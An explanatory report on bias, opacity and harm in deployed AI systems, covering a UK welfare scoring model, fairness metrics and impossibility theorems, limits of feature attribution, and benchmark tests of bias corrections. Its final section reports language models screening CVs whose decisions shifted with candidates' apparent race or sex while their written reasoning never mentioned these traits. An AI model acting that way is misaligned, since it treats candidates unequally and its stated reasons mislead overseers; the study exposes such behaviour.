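# Reducing bias, opacity and harm in deployed AI systems, and preparing to respond

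## Bias, opacity and harm, and the points at which an organisation can act

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help organisations decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and general-purpose chatbots answer the public's questions on almost any subject. A deployed system is one used on real people or real work, rather than one still being tested. Some deployed systems serve one group worse than another. Many are hard to inspect, and their errors can cause people to lose money, work or reputation. A mitigation is any measure meant to make such a harm less likely or less severe, or to repair it. Organisations can correct the data behind a system, change the model, filter its outputs, put a person in charge of the decision, stop using the system or compensate the people it harmed.

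In an invented example, a city benefits office receives 12,000 applications for housing support a year and has bought a model from a software company. The company trained the model on old files, each with a note of whether an investigation had found the applicant ineligible. The model computes a score for every new application. When the score passes a threshold, the office holds back payment and sends the file to an investigator, who asks for more documents and decides the case. All other applications go straight to payment. The company is the developer because it builds the model, and the office is the deployer because it uses the model in its own service or decisions.

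A real system comes close to this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee sees no score, does not know that the model made the referral, and also receives control cases that the model rated as low risk. DWP built the model without a third party, so it is both developer and deployer. The comparison is limited because, in a written answer published by the UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (October 2026), DWP denied using AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". DWP is also testing a second model that helps select existing claims for review, again with staff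 making the decisions, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

### Counting right and wrong flags

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people, measured by a stated metric. The choice of metric matters a great deal. Suppose the applicants to the invented office fall into two groups and everyone's true eligibility is known, though in practice it never is.

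| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible and flagged (correct flag) | 450 | 160 |
| Eligible and flagged (wrong flag) | 450 | 160 |
| Ineligible and not flagged | 550 | 240 |
| Eligible and not flagged | 8,550 | 1,440 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the system predicts, in this case ineligibility. The other four rates describe the model's flags.

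| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | ineligible ÷ all applicants | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10% | 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 900 ÷ 10,000 = 9% | 320 ÷ 2,000 = 16% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ eligible applicants | 450 ÷ 9,000 = 5% | 160 ÷ 1,600 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 450 ÷ 900 = 50% | 160 ÷ 320 = 50% |
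| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 450 ÷ 10,000 = 4.5% | 160 ÷ 2,000 = 8% |

Half of the flagged files in each group contain a real problem, so the model shows no bias by the false discovery rate. In the same 12,000 files, however, an eligible applicant in group B is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy every such metric at once. Another common measure, the impact ratio, divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Here it is 9 ÷ 16, or 0.56. Under a widely used rule of thumb, any ratio below four-fifths is a warning.

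DWP published two of these comparisons for its own model, covering April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the flags were right about equally often (a ratio of 0.97, which could be due to chance). This is nearly the pattern in the table. The false positive share equals the selection rate times the false discovery rate, so the share of non-UK nationals wrongly flagged was about 2.3 times the share of UK nationals, or a little more. Both figures look bad for applicants aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and the flags were right only 0.58 times as often.

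DWP compares how often the model flags each group and how often those flags are right, and considers a result good when both ratios move in the same direction. The model passes this test for couples, because it flagged them 0.83 times as often as single claimants and those flags were right 0.24 times as often. But the test is weak. DWP did not publish the underlying rates, but if more than about 21% of the flags on single claimants were right, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of couples than of single claimants.

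DWP counts a flag as correct when its employee refuses the payment, so an employee who is harsher towards one group makes the model look more accurate for that group. An office that investigates only flagged files never learns how many ineligible applicants it missed. DWP therefore sends its staff a random sample of low-risk requests, and by that comparison the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as chance.

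### A measured difference and unlawful discrimination

Some definitions of bias include unfairness. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) defines bias in AI as "systematic and unfair deviations" that disadvantage individuals or groups. It is more useful to separate the difference from the judgement that it is unfair, because people can agree that a difference exists while disagreeing about its fairness, and a court must settle further questions. In British law these include which characteristics the Equality Act 2010 protects, whether a practice puts people who share one at a particular disadvantage, and whether the organisation can justify the practice as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

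The dispute over the DWP model depends on this distinction. DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination", citing the human decision, the savings, and a median delay of one day for people whom the model flagged and an employee then approved. It still promised to retrain the model to shrink the gaps. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias". Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that bias in a welfare decision can give rise to a claim under the Equality Act or human rights law. DWP also maintains that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but this is doubtful because the Act defines race to include nationality.

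A gap also doesn't prove that the model uses the characteristic. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the nationality question and accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The 2.27 figure is compatible with that, because other inputs can act as proxies for nationality, or the risk itself may differ between groups. Removing a column from the data would not resolve either possibility.

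### Secrecy and complexity

Opacity means that users, affected people or overseers cannot find out how a system reaches its outputs. One cause is secrecy, when someone knows how the system works but will not disclose it. DWP withholds the architecture, version, training data and scale of use from its public record of the Advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under an exemption in freedom of information law. The IMA saw classified material on a site visit and was satisfied, but could not publish any of it, so the public has to rely on the watchdog's word. A fraud office has a reason for secrecy, since fraudsters could use a published list of risk factors.

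The other cause is complexity. A model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even its developer cannot briefly explain a single score. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights uses the term "black box" for this in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

An Austrian case shows that ending secrecy about an automated decision does not necessarily make the decision understandable. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. When she asked how the rating was made, the credit company pleaded trade secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of which of her data the company had used and how different data would have changed the result. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because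 it would not help her understand the decision. According to a summary of the ruling by the Swiss legal centre CDBF, trade secrets do not prevent disclosure to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

### Harm by decision and harm by content

When a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, there is a named person, a dated decision and a file that somebody can reopen. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives comparable examples, including workers flagged for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also heard about deepfake sexual images of women and girls. The harm there comes from the image itself, the victim may never have used the system that generated it, and copies spread beyond the operator's control.

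Suppose the office adds a chatbot to its website, and it wrongly tells a tenant that students cannot claim, so the tenant never applies. The tenant has no decision to appeal, and the error does not appear in any row of the table above. An organisation can count a scoring system's wrong flags by group, but before it can count harmful answers in generated content, someone must decide which of the countless possible answers are harmful.

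An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. If an investigator clears a wrong flag before the applicant's rent is due, so that the applicant loses nothing, the event is a near miss.

### Where an organisation can act

An organisation can intervene at any stage between the old files and the person who lost a payment. The table follows the order in which a system is built and put into use. Its last column classifies the measures as technical (changing data and software), procedural (changing the steps that staff follow) or organisational (changing the organisation's commitments or lines of authority).

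| Point of action | What it changes | Can a deployer that bought the model do it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The model learns from a fuller or more accurate record of past cases. | Partly: it controls what it feeds in, while the developer holds the training data. | Technical |
| Target of prediction | The score estimates something else, such as deliberate fraud instead of any mistake on a form. | No, short of ordering a different model. | Technical |
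| Training | The model strikes a different balance between kinds of error, or between groups. | Rarely, and only if the contract and the product allow retraining. | Technical |
| Outputs | A new threshold alters who gets a flag, or a filter blocks some of a chatbot's answers. | Usually, if the product gives access to scores or settings. | Technical |
| Interface | Staff and applicants see different information, such as reasons or a notice that AI is in use. | Partly: it can write its own notices but may not be able to alter the screens. | Technical |
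| Human review | A person with time, evidence and authority checks the flag before it has consequences. | Yes. | Procedural |
| Limits on use | The model handles fewer kinds of case, or may only advise. | Yes. | Organisational |
| Withdrawal | The system stops, or returns to an earlier version (a rollback). | It can stop; a rollback may need the developer. | Organisational |
| Redress | People who suffered harm get a correction, an apology or compensation. | Yes. | Organisational |

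The sorting is rough. Whoever picks the threshold in a settings file also decides how many eligible people the office will investigate to catch one ineligible person.

A buyer can act mostly at the points in the lower half of the table. The benefits office can hire more investigators, but it cannot find out alone whether the old files over-represent group B. Similarly, a chatbot's deployer can restrict topics and filter answers, but this does not change what the model learned. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers are too free to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot or prevent harm.

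European law divides the duties in much the same way. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's summary of *Article 26* lists what a deployer must do: follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, manage input data, monitor operation, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people whom AI-assisted decisions affect. The provider builds in the technical means for people to oversee the system. Where use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. None of these duties gives a deployer control over the training data or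 the target. A buyer has most influence over them before it signs, when it can still ask for error rates by group, access to scores and the right to return to an older version.

### A catalogue of 831 measures

Nine points of action give only a coarse picture of the choice. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers had published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted them into the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, with four categories and 23 subcategories:

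| Category | Measures | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), whistleblower protection (10) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), content safety controls (22) |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), incident response and recovery (30) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reporting (30), user rights and recourse (19) |

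Sixteen measures did not fit any category. Only about one in eight measures is technical, whereas Hashky and Ragan report that most reviews of bias research concentrate on changes to the model. Just five of the 13 frameworks contain anything on user rights and recourse. The frameworks mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and offer less to purchasers such as the benefits office.

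A count of this kind measures how often framework writers recommend something. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions, so the 127 entries on testing and auditing are not evidence that audits reduce harm. The same caution applies to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which extended the taxonomy to responses reported after incidents.

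### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on whether a measure works depends on how the measure was studied. A mathematical proof holds wherever its assumptions do, so it can rule out a correction before anyone spends money on it, but the benefits office cannot use it to estimate the size of its own gap. Researchers often make that kind of estimate with benchmarks, which are fixed datasets for comparing corrections or filters under equal conditions, though the data may be old or quite unlike the deployer's.

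Experiments with people can show whether reviewers catch more of a model's errors when they see an explanation, though participants rarely have a real caseload. Measurements in a working system cover the whole process from data to decision, but they are scarcer, and staff, applicants and rules may change during the measurement. A live trial before full launch, such as Amsterdam's trial of a corrected welfare-screening model, is the closest to a direct test for an office like the invented one.

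Auditors can report only on what they had access to. Incident records cover harm that became public and what organisations reportedly did about it, so they help readers learn what goes wrong but can't be used to calculate how often. Surveys record how ready managers say they are. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do, can reveal more, such as that none of them has the authority to switch the model off.

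## What mathematics shows about fairness corrections and explanations

Two theorems show why the hypothetical benefits office usually cannot equalise the false positive rates of groups A and B while keeping its flags equally reliable for both.

Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, answered that high-risk ratings were correct about as often for black defendants as for white ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible. Because recorded reoffending differed between the groups, equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

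### Deriving the false positive rate

The proof uses two more rates. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The detection rate is the share of people with the predicted property whom the model flags. Suppose a group has N people, base rate p, precision v and detection rate d.

1. The property holds for pN people, and the model correctly flags dpN of them.
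2. Correct flags are a share v of all flags, so there are dpN ÷ v flags in total, of which dpN × (1 − v) ÷ v are wrong.
3. The property is absent in (1 − p)N people. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the identity:

**false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d**

Suppose a model has 80% precision and 80% detection in two new groups, C and D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
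| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The base rates, precision and detection rate together determine the last row. The groups differ there by a factor of four because their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. For COMPAS, the recorded base rates were 51% and 39%, which account for a factor of about 1.6 by the same arithmetic. A higher detection rate among black defendants widened the gap further.

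At least one of these measures has to differ between groups, and the consequences depend on which one. Cutting group C's false positive rate to 5% while holding precision at 80% would lower its detection rate from 80% to 20%. Chouldechova calculated that, with the equivalent change, COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting precision differ may be preferable in some cases, although a flag then means something different in each group.

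Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration within groups: among people in either group who score 30%, the property must hold for 30%. The other two conditions require both groups to have the same average score, y, among people with the property, and the same average score, x, among people without it. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the property, so

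**(1 − p)x + py = p**

This means that x equals 1 − y in group C and a quarter of 1 − y in group D. Both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and there is no conflict. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

### What the theorems leave open

When base rates differ between groups, no model can have equal precision, detection rates and false positive rates across them, unless it makes no wrong flags or no right ones. This does not limit how small the errors can be. If precision and detection in the example both rise to 90%, both groups are better off. Their false positive rates fall to 10% and 2.5%, and the gap between them halves from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

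Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, generalized this to scores that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and score imbalance between them equals a "total unfairness budget". The budget is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the property and its share of the people without it. The developer cannot change the second factor but can reduce the first by making the model more accurate. Treating the flags in the example as a two-valued score, the step from 80% to 90% cuts the budget by about 45%. A correction only moves unfairness from one kind to another if accuracy stays the same, and it increases the total if accuracy falls. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the budget can be small even when the gaps are large.

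Approximate equality is also possible if the tolerance is loose enough. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjusted existing models so that selection rates, error rates and precision were all approximately equal on COMPAS and census income data, with nearly the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Their method uses each person's group when making the decision, which can raise a discrimination claim under American law. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, as the tolerance tightens, near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

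Removing group information from the data does not solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ between groups, removing this information both overall and within each outcome class also removes all predictive signal.

### When the recorded base rate is wrong

The base rates in these calculations come from records that may be biased. Chouldechova raises this concern about her own data, which show who was caught, not who reoffended. In the statistics she cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test on the records can give misleading results.

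A benefits office has the same difficulty. Suppose 20% of applicants in each of two groups are ineligible, but investigators find every case in one group and only half the cases in the other. The recorded base rates are then 20% and 10%. The theorems still hold for the recorded outcomes, but the conflict between metrics comes from uneven investigation, and better records would remove it. Uneven investigation can also hide a real difference between groups.

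Some outcomes are never recorded. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give the example of a lender, who learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions that keep the true gap below a chosen limit, even though only the observed gap can be measured. An office would have to justify those conditions in its own case. Checking a random sample of unflagged files, as DWP does, is more direct, though it still relies on the judgement of the employees who check them.

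### Levelling down

Suppose the office insists on equal false positive rates for groups C and D. It could leave group C alone and wrongly flag 120 more people in group D, for a total of 160 out of 800. Both rates would then be 20%, but nobody in group C would be better off. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

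An equality constraint permits this because it concerns only the difference between groups, which is zero whether both are at 5% or 20%. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) links the practice to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even if no one benefits. Its examples include drops in performance when developers enforce parity with the toolkits Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. It cautions that the usual parity reports do not show whether such losses were necessary. The practice is older than machine learning. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand.

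A loss to one group is not always levelling down, because it may be needed to help another group. If an office can carry out only 500 investigations, giving one group more of them leaves fewer for the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses caused by limited capacity from those the correction method adds. In cancer screening, for example, missing more tumours in men is levelling down because it does not help find any in women.

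A constraint can rule out levelling down by setting a separate limit for each group. The office could require a false positive rate of at most 10% in group C and at most 5% in group D, and flagging more eligible people in D would then break the rule. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses minimum rates of this kind and warns that adding a demand for equality brings back the risk of levelling down. The current model may be unable to meet the limits, in which case the office needs better data or more staff.

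*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) offers another safeguard: choosing the model that gives the largest relative improvement over the existing model to whichever group improves least. The existing model scores zero for every group, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen model must score at least zero and no group's average loss can rise. Individual members of a group may still do worse.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

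Replacing one model with another could change which people receive wrong predictions. The table compares the model from the worked example with an invented alternative.

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group C: correct and wrong flags | 400 and 100 | 370 and 70 |
| Group D: correct and wrong flags | 160 and 40 | 180 and 60 |
| Errors, including missed cases | 280 | 280 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
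| Selection rates, C and D | 50% and 20% | 44% and 24% |
| False positive rates, C and D | 20% and 5% | 14% and 7.5% |

The two models are equally accurate overall, but the gap in selection rates is 30 percentage points in one and 20 in the other. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its first one, although finding the least discriminatory is hard. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a model drawn at random from the equally good ones may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them. The choice also affects individuals, since one model flags some people whom the other does not.

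This matters in American law, where a firm can be liable if a plaintiff shows that another procedure would have served its business equally well with less disparity. Laufer and colleagues calculated the highest utility possible with equal selection rates, defining utility as the detection rate minus a weighted false positive rate. With equal weights, that maximum is 0.77 for groups C and D, while the original model reaches only 0.69. A rule with no gap and higher utility is therefore mathematically possible. But the rule that reaches 0.77 uses everyone's true outcome, and it closes the gap by wrongly flagging 300 people in group D. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a developer could train such a model or that the model would be desirable.

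Laufer and colleagues showed that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. But a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the best rule. A more practical problem is that a sufficiently flexible rule can memorise past applicants and appear both accurate and fair. Developers can detect this only by testing the rule on new data.

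The same researchers retrained a model up to 100 times on census income data and kept the version with the smallest gap. For one type of model, this reduced the gap on new data by about one percentage point and slightly raised utility. On a small German credit dataset, they found no significant reduction. Even in the successful case, the chosen version had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time, so a developer searching in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory.

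*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The rule caps the expected gain from training one more model by multiplying a limit on the chance of beating the best model so far by a limit on the size of the improvement. After 101 models, the limit on that chance is about 7% at 95% confidence. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, one more model can be expected to remove at most about 0.7 points, before allowing for errors in measuring the gaps. In the paper's experiments on credit, employment and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. The guarantee covers repeated runs of one training procedure, so different data or a different target might still do better. American regulators and courts have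 not settled how much a firm must spend on the search.

### What feature attribution cannot reveal

The best-known impossibility results on opacity concern feature attribution, a form of post hoc explanation in which a separate method gives each input a number for its contribution to a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score over a set of comparison cases. Linearity means that, if a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

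Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.6, while the average score is 0.4. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be +0.2. This is true whether slightly more income would raise or lower the applicant's score, because the attribution is calculated by comparing the applicant with distant cases.

The theorem extends this to many inputs under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with some comparison cases outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bends elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Then, for any two behaviours near the applicant, such as a rising and a falling score, there are two models that each show one of them but have identical attributions. For any test based only on the attribution, the guaranteed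 chances of recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean every attribution is misleading, but the experiments suggest the problem is common. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test, while simpler methods that use only inputs near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular data.

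The limitation affects the right to learn how different data would have changed a result, which the EU's court recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Attributions show this when the model is linear, and the model's gradient (its local slope) shows it for very small changes. Otherwise, the dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can establish, with over 90% sensitivity, whether 5% changes in ten inputs move the output by more than 1%, provided the output cannot change too steeply. A deployer can do this without understanding the model's internals, but needs permission to run the model that many times.

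When inputs are correlated, as income and rent might be, one model may rely more on income and another, equally accurate, more on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can then match each model, stay the same across models and avoid ties all at once. A ranking that allows ties can meet the other two conditions, so an explanation might name income and rent together without saying which mattered more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also obtains a positive result by attributing a prediction to groups of inputs.

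## Benchmark tests of bias corrections and output filters

Researchers test bias corrections by applying them to benchmark datasets and comparing the resulting models with uncorrected ones. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, groups the corrections by when developers make them. Developers can change the data before training, what the model optimises during training, or the model's outputs after training.

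### Reweighing the data

In an invented example, an employer has files on 100 past applicants, each labeled positive if the applicant got an interview. Group A has 60 people and 30 positive labels, and group B has 40 people and 10 positive labels. A model that learns from these files will tend to score group B lower, because only 25% of group B got an interview, compared with 50% of group A.

Reweighing keeps every file but changes how much it counts in training. Each combination of group and label gets its own weight:

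**weight = (people in the group × people with the label) ÷ (all people × people with both)**

This is the number of people there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

| Group and label | Actual people | People if unrelated | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 24 |
| A, negative | 30 | 36 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B, positive | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 16 |
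| B, negative | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 24 |

After weighting, the positive rate is 40% in both group A (24 ÷ 60) and group B (16 ÷ 40), the same as the original rate for all 100 people.

New applicants have no weights, so equal rates in training do not guarantee equal rates in use. If next year's applicants resemble the old ones, and the retrained model selects 80% of those who merit a positive label and 20% of the rest in both groups, it would select 50% of group A and 35% of group B.

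*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) describes four other ways to change the data, including one that edits the inputs so that they correlate less with group membership.

### Changing the training or the outputs

Ordinary training searches for the model with the smallest error. A fairness penalty changes the quantity to minimise:

**error + λ × gap between groups**

The developer chooses the number λ (lambda). Suppose one model has an error rate of 14% and a gap of 30 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 16% and a gap of 10 points. Each model's total is its error rate plus λ times its gap, and the model with the lower total is selected. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 15.5 and 16.5, so the more accurate model is selected. With λ at 0.2, they are 20 and 18, so the model with the smaller gap is selected. The totals are equal when λ is 0.1, where the developer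 accepts one extra point of error for every ten points removed from the gap.

A fairness constraint sets a fixed limit on the gap between groups, such as 10 points, and the developer looks for the model with the smallest error within that limit. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's outputs, and training penalises the first model when the second is correct.

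A developer can also change the score an applicant needs without changing the model. If 50% of group A score above 60 and 50% of group B score above 52, using those two thresholds gives both groups the same selection rate. Criscuolo and colleagues tested a tool that searches for the best-performing thresholds under a chosen fairness rule. When no pair of thresholds meets the rule exactly, the tool decides some cases at random.

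Group thresholds are legally difficult because an applicant from group A with a score of 55 fails, while one from group B with the same score passes. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and an AI hiring score may well count as such a test. Group thresholds also require knowing every applicant's group, whereas reweighing and penalties need that information only in training. Criscuolo and colleagues note that outside healthcare, privacy rules usually prevent organisations from collecting it.

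### Large comparisons on tabular data

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) compared 17 bias correction methods on eight tasks. The methods improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios but worsened both fairness and predictive performance in 25%. No method gave the best balance between the two in every scenario.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined who gains and who loses from bias corrections. They applied eight methods, five of them recent, to datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs, using four kinds of model. In each dataset they compared a traditionally privileged group, such as men in the income data, with an unprivileged one. The table gives average results over 32 tasks for one method from each stage. "Qualified" people are those who have the favourable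 label in the records.

| Correction | Privileged group selected | Unprivileged group selected | Qualified privileged people selected | Qualified unprivileged people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing (data) | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing (training) | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates (outputs) | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

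All three methods narrowed both gaps on average, partly by rejecting more of the qualified people in the privileged group. With reweighing, the gap among qualified people reversed slightly.

Across all eight methods, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. Earlier researchers had found levelling down in image and text tasks. This difference may arise because large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then fail on new data. The tabular models had an average training error of 9% and affected the groups in much the same way on training data and new data.

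"Zero-sum" is a little strong, since nothing in these datasets fixes the total number of favourable outcomes. Chen and colleagues used this flexibility by applying the leading method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, accuracy did not change significantly in 28 of 32 tasks, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. But the gap in selection rates between groups was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could not do this. The method also treats people differently by group at the moment of decision, so it faces the same legal difficulty as group thresholds. Chen and colleagues also tried a simple group threshold that equalised selection rates, but it was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the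 32 tasks.

Criscuolo and colleagues tested 12 techniques on seven health datasets, with six kinds of model, 11 fairness metrics and four performance metrics. The techniques that did best on fairness lowered accuracy and the F1 score (which combines precision and the detection rate) by about 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most differences between techniques were not statistically significant.

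A model with high accuracy can still be dangerous. On data about heart attack patients, a technique called optimised pre-processing raised the number of fairness metrics satisfied to nine out of 11, from between four and six. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths that the model predicted fell from 96% to 36%. Because only about 8% of these patients died, a model can miss most of the deaths and still be right about nearly everyone.

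A weak model can also pass fairness tests easily. On records of American diabetes patients, the uncorrected models satisfied at least nine of the 11 metrics, and Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that correction may be unnecessary in such cases. Yet the most accurate of these models was right only 61.6% of the time, and giving every patient the more common label would have been right about 57% of the time. A model that predicts so poorly can hardly separate the groups. The study also did not compare the correction techniques on equal terms. The one that ranked first for accuracy had performed extremely poorly until the researchers gave it a balanced subset of about 1,000 records and only the most relevant inputs.

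### Reported success in health models

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies from before the release of ChatGPT and found that 86% reported success in reducing bias. This figure is not directly comparable to the 46% in the comparison of 17 methods, because a study can try several corrections and report success overall, whereas the comparison counted every scenario. The researchers in each health study also decided for themselves what counted as success, and none tested a correction in live care.

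Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect publication bias, meaning that successes are more likely than failures to be published. The bias would have to be strong to explain the whole difference. If corrections worked in 46% of attempts, and researchers published nine in ten successes but only one in eight failures, 86% of the published attempts would be successes. Such strong bias may be unlikely, but generous definitions of success could account for part of the difference. A hospital should therefore not treat 86% as the chance that a correction will work on its own model.

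### Prompts, further training and internal edits

An employer that asks a general-purpose language model to screen CVs gives it free text, often with no column for race or sex and no numerical threshold. The employer can add an instruction against bias to the prompt. Someone with access to the model itself can train it further or edit its internal representations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text.

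Instructions against bias work much less well in realistic tests than in simple ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models CVs that differed only in details signalling race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With plain prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. For the open model Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

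The gaps were also hard to predict. When three commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%. Removing the diversity language from the company description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which one model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned these traits.

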